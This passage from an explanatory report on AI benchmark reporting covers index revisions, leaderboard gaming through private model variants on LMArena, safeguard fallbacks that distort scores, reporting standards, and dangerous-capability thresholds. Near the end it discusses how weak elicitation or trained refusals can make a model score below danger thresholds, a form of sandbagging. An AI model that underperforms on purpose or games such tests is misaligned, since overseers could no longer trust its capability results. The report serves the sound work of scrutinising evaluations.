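| AutomationBench-AA | Jobs across business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
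| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | No | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | 15% | 132 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | 66 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | 70 | 3 | Yes | No |
| CritPt, hard subset | Research physics | 10% | 40 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and false answers | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | No | Yes |
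| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No | No |

The tests fall into four categories, and the index is the average of the four category scores:

index = (knowledge work + coding + science + general) / 4

Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories. The average is 26, which matches its published total. AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because it produces an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Raschka gives the conversion as

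points = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

with the result kept between 0 and 100. A gain of 90 Elo points is therefore worth 4.5 points on AA-Briefcase and about 0.7 on the index.

Hill-Smith said in the interview that Artificial Analysis repeats tests until it can be confident in the index to within about one point. But repeating tests doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. The four coding and science tests in version 5.0 make up half the index, yet have only 40 to 132 tasks each. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, those four would leave a 95% margin of about 1.7 points either way, even with unlimited runs. Small gaps between leading models are therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on other tasks of the same kind.

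Artificial Analysis tests models at several effort levels and reports each score separately. It gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 at maximum effort, 55 at extra-high and high, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Medium is the default, so a customer who never changes the setting gets a model that scores five points below the headline score. Artificial Analysis also reports that Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 6.6 at medium.

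The company has changed its harnesses too. For GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, it built its own harness, Stirrup, which lets a model search the web, run code and handle files. In June it raised the turn limit from 100 to 250. In September it switched Terminal-Bench from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent. It also publishes a separate Coding Agent Index, which ranks combinations of model and harness, such as Astra in Codex or Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Testers of coding agents are divided over whether to measure how good the model is in a common harness or how good the product is, and Artificial Analysis measures both.

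The choice of grader can also change a score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests with a single newer model from OpenAI, which it had checked against human judgments. It also updated another test. Most models' scores on the index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

### What revisions did to the scores

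Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026 because leading models had nearly mastered some tests and because developers could tune their models to the public tests. The table tracks four models across these revisions.

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before v4.1 (early June) | 64.9 | – | – | – |
| v4.1 (16 June) | 60 | – | – | – |
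| v4.1.1 (August) | 62.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| v4.3 (September) | 50 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| v5.0 (autumn) | – | – | 57 | – |

The 61.2 in OpenAI's launch table and the later 57 are both correct. They differ because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because Astra got worse. Astra also did not improve by four points after September. The Decoder reported that an earlier revision, in January 2026, had lowered the top score from 73 to 50.

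The order also changed. Under version 4.1.1, Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and 0.3 ahead of Sol. Under version 4.3, it tied with Fable 5.1 and led Sol by six points. Artificial Analysis had announced version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after Astra's release, and version 4.3 followed within days. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable through recent launches, though a reader could suspect that it adjusted the index to suit Astra. The tests it added partly support its explanation. Astra led on three of them, but Claude models led on AA-Briefcase, which had the largest weight of the new tests. Still, a tester has some influence over which model ranks first at a given time because it chooses when to revise the ranking.

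Revising an index can also leave old models without a current score. Raschka found that only 15 of the 87 models he could match to an Artificial Analysis page had a version 5.0 score in early November. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index for this reason. It switched to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates how hard each benchmark is by using results from models tested on several benchmarks. This lets it place old and new models on one scale even if they don't share a test. The estimates change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data.

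Each revision also gave more weight to private tests, whose share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and, by the table above, 60% in 5.0. Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them but also stops readers from checking them for errors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, applies that term to any organization that hides part of its testing, including the ranking site Chatbot Arena and the data company Scale AI. Stanford's approach has the opposite weakness, since anyone can train on HELM's public prompts as well as check them.

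### Who pays Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free. It earns money by selling businesses subscriptions to its reports on choosing AI systems and by running private tests for companies that build AI. The founders say nobody can pay to appear in the public rankings or to get a better result. Its investors include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo. In November 2026 it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind.

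Some of the companies that Artificial Analysis ranks can also be its clients or partners. This is a conflict of interest, although nothing in the public record suggests that it has changed a score. The company's best safeguard is a practice it calls "mystery shopper". A developer that gives a tester special access before a launch could give that tester a better model than customers will get, so Artificial Analysis opens accounts that the developer can't recognize and repeats its tests through them. Hill-Smith says developers accept this because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

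### Epoch AI's retest of o3

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while every other model was below 2%. On 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, gives most of the reasons for the gap. Chen had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", so the December score probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI also used a newer edition of FrontierMath and probably a different setup from OpenAI's. TechRepublic adds that the December model was a prerelease version. With so many differences, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

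OpenAI's December figures included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden it. But people remembered the 25% score, which buyers couldn't get from the released model. Epoch AI's test corrected this impression four months later.

Epoch AI also measured a lower score for o3-mini than OpenAI reported. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems, and admitted, "We lack full insight into their methods."

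Epoch AI's independence is harder to establish on FrontierMath, because OpenAI commissioned and paid for the benchmark's 300 core problems and has exclusive access to some of them. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. It did publish a score far below OpenAI's own, which is good evidence that the money didn't determine the result. But OpenAI's access to the problems could still help its models on any test that uses them, no matter who runs it.

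A neutral tester can also be wrong about the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Until then, it had graded every model against the same faulty answer key, so the comparison was consistent but inaccurate. According to the same page, Epoch AI lets a model run Python and use up to a million tokens per problem, and requires it to submit an answer after 660,000. A developer that sets looser limits will probably report a higher score.

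### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

Developers can also influence a neutral test through what they submit. Chatbot Arena, which the company LMArena runs, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking from pairwise contests. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

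P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where A and B stand for the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download didn't seem that good. Meta had submitted a different variant, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers users had compared, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

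LMArena had treated every model the same way, so the voting wasn't at fault. Meta's rating was for a model that customers couldn't use, much like Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 256 parallel answers. Unlike Anthropic, which disclosed at the time that customers couldn't use the tested version, Meta did not say so clearly.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that a few companies could test many private variants on the Arena and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 such variants before Llama 4's release. The paper also found that large developers received much more of the Arena's data, and estimated that even limited extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112% in relative terms.

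In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. It pointed out that it publishes scores only for the models developers release, and it disputed that submitting many variants gives much of an advantage.

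That dispute is partly about the study's simulation, in which testing 20 variants produced a gain of 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a set of technical objections, reports that 50 identical submissions ended up with almost the same rating, and that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the study assumed the variants would differ.

A rough calculation supports the objection as far as luck is concerned. With 2,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. The luckiest of 20 identical models would be rated about 15 points too high on average, and this advantage would fade as new votes came in. A developer could expect to gain 100 points by picking the best of 20 variants only if their ratings typically differed by more than 50 points.

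But developers submit variants that differ, for example in length, tone and formatting, rather than 27 copies of the same model. A developer that keeps the variant voters like best learns what Arena visitors prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage. Those preferences may not be what makes a model useful elsewhere. LMArena's simulation doesn't address this. Willison made a related objection to LMArena's first reply, saying that letting companies choose among dozens of private results gives them an incentive to game the ranking and hides information about how their models are developing. LMArena's new rules address lucky scores better than they address models tailored to Arena voters.

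### Models that refuse or hand over tasks

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made it unclear which model a tester was measuring. Its safeguards screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the safeguards flagged. Testers who used the paid interface got a refusal, and could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a failure. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could miss it.

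Testers handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the answers from Opus 4.8, which supplied about 8% of the total, and has since labelled such scores "with fallback". Vals AI published one set of scores that included these answers and another that counted them as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the model's score on the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th. ARC Prize declined to run its official tests because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private games.

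Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the tasks by which model did them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to the 23.8% for GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards handed over to Opus 4.8. The tasks that the safeguards let through are not a random sample, so the 22.8% isn't a reliable estimate of Fable 5's ability on the whole test.

Anthropic reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. The difference suggests that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by up to 3.7 points. Outsiders couldn't check the higher score because they had no access to Mythos 5.

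Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 show how much a score depends on the counting method. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks for this model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the first two rows below and the number of tasks that involved a fallback. The last row follows from those numbers.

| How to count fallback tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model's answer | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 22.9% (60 of 262) |
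| Count as a failure | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 10.7% (28 of 262) |
| Leave out | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

On Terminal-Bench, 23 runs involved a fallback and 16 of those succeeded. On SRE Bench, the safeguards intervened in three quarters of the tasks, so the score with fallbacks mostly measures older models.

The top row is relevant to customers who have set up a fallback, and the second row to those who haven't. Evaluators of dangerous capability care about what Fable 5.1 could do without safeguards, which neither of these rows measures. The bottom row comes closer, but only for the kinds of task that the safeguards allow. Vals AI's method is the best of these because it publishes both scores and the number of tasks affected, so a reader can work out the third score. All of these scores can go out of date without a new release, since Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any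 time.

### When two testers measure the same models

Artificial Analysis tested the September models on two benchmarks that also appear in OpenAI's launch table. The AutomationBench rows below show the share of tasks on which a model met every condition.

| Benchmark and model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% |
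| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |

The AutomationBench scores agree closely, and Artificial Analysis ran Zapier's private tasks itself, so this is good evidence that the scores in OpenAI's table were sound. But Artificial Analysis uses a version that gives partial credit for its own index, and Astra gets 68.5% on that version. Someone who saw both figures without their scoring rules would think one was wrong.

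On Terminal-Bench, both OpenAI models score higher in Artificial Analysis's run and both Claude models score lower. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 grows from about 2 points to 7. The common harness, mini-SWE-agent, may suit OpenAI's models better, or the developers' own harnesses may have helped Claude more. Safeguards may also have contributed, because Fable 5.1's score includes fallback answers. With only 66 tasks, much of the change could also be due to chance.

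Independent tests can also reverse a small lead. OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol on DeepSWE, using each model's best result at any effort level. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models in Codex for its Coding Agent Index and measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. With 113 tasks, neither gap is large enough to show which model is better, but together the results give readers no reason to believe OpenAI's claim of progress on this benchmark.

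Independent testing makes scores comparable within one tester's table, on one version of its tests, as long as the tester states the effort level and how it treated refusals. Scores from different testers still aren't interchangeable, and independent testing can't show which harness is fair. Readers can trust a large lead that appears in several testers' results, but they should treat the order of models a few points apart as unknown.

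The supply of such tests is also uncertain. When Artificial Analysis started, its founders paid for all its testing themselves, which cost some hundreds of dollars. Reasoning models and long agent tasks have made the same work far more expensive, and *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warns that fewer laboratories will be able to confirm or challenge developers' results. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that creating good benchmarks is a harder problem than paying to run them. In his view, developers know how to raise a score once they have a target, but testers have no comparable method for creating benchmarks that are still meaningful for the strongest models.

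## Attempts at a common reporting standard

Independent testers cover only some models and benchmarks. For the rest, readers depend on scores that developers, researchers and leaderboards publish in their own formats, often without the settings used to produce them. Since 2025, researchers, an industry group and several governments have proposed common ways to report these scores. Most proposals ask testers to disclose their settings but let them choose which to use.

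### One format for all results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard file format for test results and a public database that uses it. Each record describes one run of a test and lists who ran it, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file contains the model's answer to every question.

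The format requires few fields, because a stricter standard would have excluded many existing results. Converters translate the output of three widely used testing libraries (HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's), so people who use those libraries don't have to fill in forms. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Contributors can convert or copy other people's results, so the size of the database doesn't show that developers have adopted the format.

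The database keeps conflicting results. For example, it has two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different testing software. The answer files can help explain such conflicts, and they can reveal faults that a list of settings would not. The researchers reran three models on fourteen HELM tests and compared the results answer by answer. In one test, the two runs had used different examples, although both had followed the same recipe. In another, the official run had recorded empty answers from the Pythia models and scored them zero.

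### What Evaluation Cards found

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used this database to build a website that shows what information is missing from each published score. To decide what a good report should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed 12 people who run tests or use the results. The site combines the test records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that only the developer has reported, and conflicting scores for the same model. It leaves unpublished values blank. In the words of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* site, "We do not impute." Like the file format, the cards do not prescribe test settings, and they do not grade developers.

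In June 2026 the site covered 101,955 results from 30 organizations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked whether each record included the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For most tests they required only the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For tests of agents, they also required a plan and limits for the run.

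| Results checked | Number | Share lacking at least one required setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, by model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 96.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 5,079 | 98% |
| All results for GPT-5 | 213 | 95% |

Only 104 of the MMLU-Pro results had both settings. Even these may not be repeatable, because the minimum doesn't include the wording of the prompt.

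In another respect, the figures may understate disclosure, because a setting missing from the database may still appear in the original publication. Every agent result in the database lacked a plan and limits, yet some testers publish limits, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified. The database's converters have therefore probably missed some disclosures. Developers also do worse than independent testers by the same measure. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

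Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of the pairs were reported by only one party. The researchers found 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise, especially on short tests.

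Some gaps between reported scores are large. Three organizations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, 11 models had scores that differed by more than the threshold under different setups, and 6 had scores that differed by more than the threshold between reporters. The most striking example is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the testing group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. If so, the gap shows why a report needs the exact model name, but it is not evidence about the effects of prompts or software.

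### Publishing agent scores with their harness

The list of settings needed for a rerun is much longer for an agent, because the harness software affects every step. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that every published agent score come with a "harness card" that describes this software in seven parts. The card does not fix any settings, and the proposal, a position paper by university researchers, is not binding.

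The paper reports that, in its own experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the most elaborate of three harnesses. To show what the card adds, the table compares its proposed fields with what the paper discloses about that score.

| Part of the card | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Docker container; 50 steps at most; 120 seconds per step | Network access; file access; time limit for the whole task |
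| Tools | Short tool descriptions; structured error messages; which errors trigger a retry | The list of tools |
| Context | 32,000 tokens at most; summaries of older steps; five relevant earlier steps retrieved | Whether any memory persists; caching |
| Scheduling | Three attempts after a failed tool call; can go back up to three checkpoints | Whether the agent can delegate work |
| Observability | Full logs; last ten checkpoints kept | Format of the logs |
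| Verification | Self-check at each step; checks for repeated actions; empty answers rejected | Whether the harness itself runs tests |
| Governance | Permissions based on a list of allowed tools | The list; handling of passwords; any human approval |

Even the researchers who designed the card left gaps in it. The card also has no explicit field for the text of the instructions, the model's reasoning effort, or the computer's memory limit. Memory limits alone changed Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores by six points. Elsewhere, the paper says the researchers used the developers' default settings and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens.

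These details are still useful. The 63.5% looks low beside the 78.0% that Vals AI measured for the older GPT-5.3 Codex on the full benchmark. The limits on steps, context and reply length may explain the gap, and a reader who didn't know about them might conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse. Readers can't check the 74.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE in this way, because OpenAI doesn't name the harness.

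Zhang and colleagues support their proposal by comparing three models in three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They calculate that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio depends heavily on their choice of three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and one deliberately bare harness. The order of the models also changed between harnesses, but gaps of 5 points or less on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance. Such a check can be cheap, as all nine combinations together cost about $216 to run.

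A harness card doesn't show how many other harnesses a developer tried. A developer could test ten, publish the best score, and accurately fill in the card for the harness that produced it. The paper acknowledges that disclosure alone may not solve this problem.

### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The team came from Stanford University, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and research groups including GovAI and METR.

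STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about a test. It covers the threat the test relates to, how many questions it has, how it was graded, which version of the model was tested, and which safeguards were on. It also covers elicitation (the effort made to bring out the model's full ability), the uncertainty in the score, results under other test conditions, and how human experts did. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an outside body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen it.

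STREAM covers how a test is reported, not the settings it is run with, so a badly designed test could still get full marks. No developer appears to have formally adopted it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard did, so they show what developers disclosed without it. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another 8 were only partly met. No report met the remaining 7, and none described its elicitation in full.

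None of the three reports, published between April and June, included an example question either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) had advised in March that reports include one, with hazardous details removed if necessary, and the Forum is the developers' own industry group. This is modest evidence that advice alone doesn't change much, at least within a few months.

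The o3 report also shows that a score can mislead readers even when they know the setting used. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests models on laboratory problems, and stated that the model had to pick one correct answer per question. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer, and measured o3 at 44% and o1 at 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published. But a result in a second format, which STREAM calls for, could have revealed a difference that the easier format hid.

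Organizations that test models for developers have gone further toward a common standard than the developers have. SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and uses it to keep its assessments independent and transparent.

### Government guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST calls the guidance preliminary and voluntary, and addresses it to developers, customers and independent testers. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy isn't enough, and urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of testing as well.

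The European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a group of AI safety institutes. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for independent testers that builds on the NIST draft.

Under the guidance, testers should always grade every model's answers by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A tester measuring the best a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its ability.

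To keep that freedom from inflating scores, the guidance tells testers to tune settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. Of all these proposals, this last one comes closest to showing whether a tester would have kept a setting that lowered the score.

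The split makes final scores on small benchmarks less precise. Only about 40 to 59 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would remain for the final score. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to about 5 to 6. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester who makes few changes could tune on far fewer questions. The guidance also leaves tests of agents largely to other documents, including the NIST draft, although those tests have the most settings to choose from.

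NIST is also trying an approach that relies less on disclosure. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Developers can't tune their settings to unseen questions, but someone still has to choose the settings for the test.

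### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about test settings. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires tests to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). The appendix also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and mentions adapting computation, harnesses and tools, but it sets no values for them. Developers sign the code voluntarily, and these rules cover tests for severe risks, so a company can follow them all and still publish a launch chart comparing coding scores from different test settings.

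The American state laws impose safety duties on developers but don't prescribe a prompt, a harness or a number of attempts for tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These summaries can omit the harness or the reasoning effort. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and rapid reports of serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may well ask how a developer ran its tests.

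### Disclosure or fixed settings

The industry consortium MLCommons has long run benchmarks with fixed settings. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computers train and run AI models, and chip makers such as NVIDIA submit results. In the "closed" division, entrants must use the same model, so that differences in results come from the computers. The "open" division lets them change the model. Batzner and colleagues count MLPerf among the shared protocols that have made results easier to compare and reproduce. They modelled the development of their own format on Croissant, an MLCommons standard for describing datasets.

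Fixing the settings is harder when the model itself is being tested, because different models suit different settings. Giving models five worked examples was a sensible standard for MMLU until developers trained models to follow plain instructions. ARC Prize's minimal harness turned out to discard the private reasoning that OpenAI's model relied on. A fixed setting can therefore become outdated or favour one developer, even if nobody intended it to.

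Disclosure avoids this problem, since a developer can adopt a better method as soon as it finds one. But two fully documented scores may still not be comparable. Google labelled the different methods behind the Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 scores it reported, but the headline comparison was still misleading. Disclosure also leaves readers to check whether scores are comparable, and most of them look only at the score. More than half of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's audit copied rivals' scores, which gives a fair comparison only when both developers used the same settings.

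A fixed public setting is the better default for a chart that ranks models, as long as it has a version number and the organizers update it when it stops working for some models. Developers should be able to add a score from their own setup if they disclose the settings and show the fixed-setting score beside it. The fixed score limits what a developer can choose after seeing the results, and the developer's own score shows what the fixed setup may be missing. ARC Prize's two scores for each leading model come close to this arrangement.

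### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

Rivals need a shared measure even more if they want to use it to restrain one another. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

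To measure it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigns to each successive piece. If L is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities and N is the number of pieces, then

perplexity = e^(L / N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A lower score is better. The score depends on how the text is split into pieces, as Batzner and colleagues show for two older models on the same text.

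| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word. The models' predictions are the same in both cases, and only N, the number of units the score is averaged over, has changed. The figures imply that Llama's tokenizer split the text into about 28% more tokens than words, compared with 5% for OPT's. Shorter pieces are easier to predict, which makes Llama look better per token.

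A developer would want to report the lower figure for prediction error on an ordinary leaderboard but the higher one under a limit on capability, because a model that seems worse at predicting text could stay below the limit for longer. The companies could agree to divide the total error by the number of bytes, which is the same for every model given the same text. They would still have to agree on the text, how much of it the model is given before each prediction, and which version of the model to test. Training a model as a chat assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company could look more restrained by testing the assistant instead of the model it started from.

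Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the differences between tokens and words support at least part of his objection.

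One advantage of perplexity over the benchmarks in launch charts is that developers can't change it by adding voting, search tools or a better harness. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much these help. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would not have changed its perplexity.

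## Tests of dangerous capability

A developer selling a coding model has good reason to test it with the best harness and the highest effort. The incentive can reverse when a test measures whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. A high score still helps advertise the model's skill, but the developer may then have to delay the release, limit who can use the model and pay for stronger safeguards. A developer can avoid these consequences with a low score, which it can get by putting less effort into elicitation.

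GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities brought OpenAI publicity but also led it to delay and restrict the model. Near the top of its launch page, OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two risk levels, in cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and it warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. OpenAI accepted these delays and restrictions, so it evidently did not test Astra weakly to stay below the threshold, although it chose the tests, the settings and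 the threshold itself.

### How a threshold turns a score into a decision

In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. No test measures either directly, so OpenAI gives each test an "indicative threshold", often the 80th-percentile expert score. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level.

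| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions in these areas, so a more cautious model could look less capable. The last column corrects for this by counting every refusal as a right answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people normally learn only in a laboratory, this raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it. The two scores are consistent with 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

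Astra passed three of the four tests with the correction and two without it. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High. It doesn't say how many passes that rating requires, so readers can't tell whether two passes would have changed the decision.

A pass on a danger test is stronger evidence than a failure. Let S(e) be a model's score when the tester makes effort e, and let S* be the highest score anyone could get from the model by any method. Luck and faulty tests aside,

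S(e) ≤ S*

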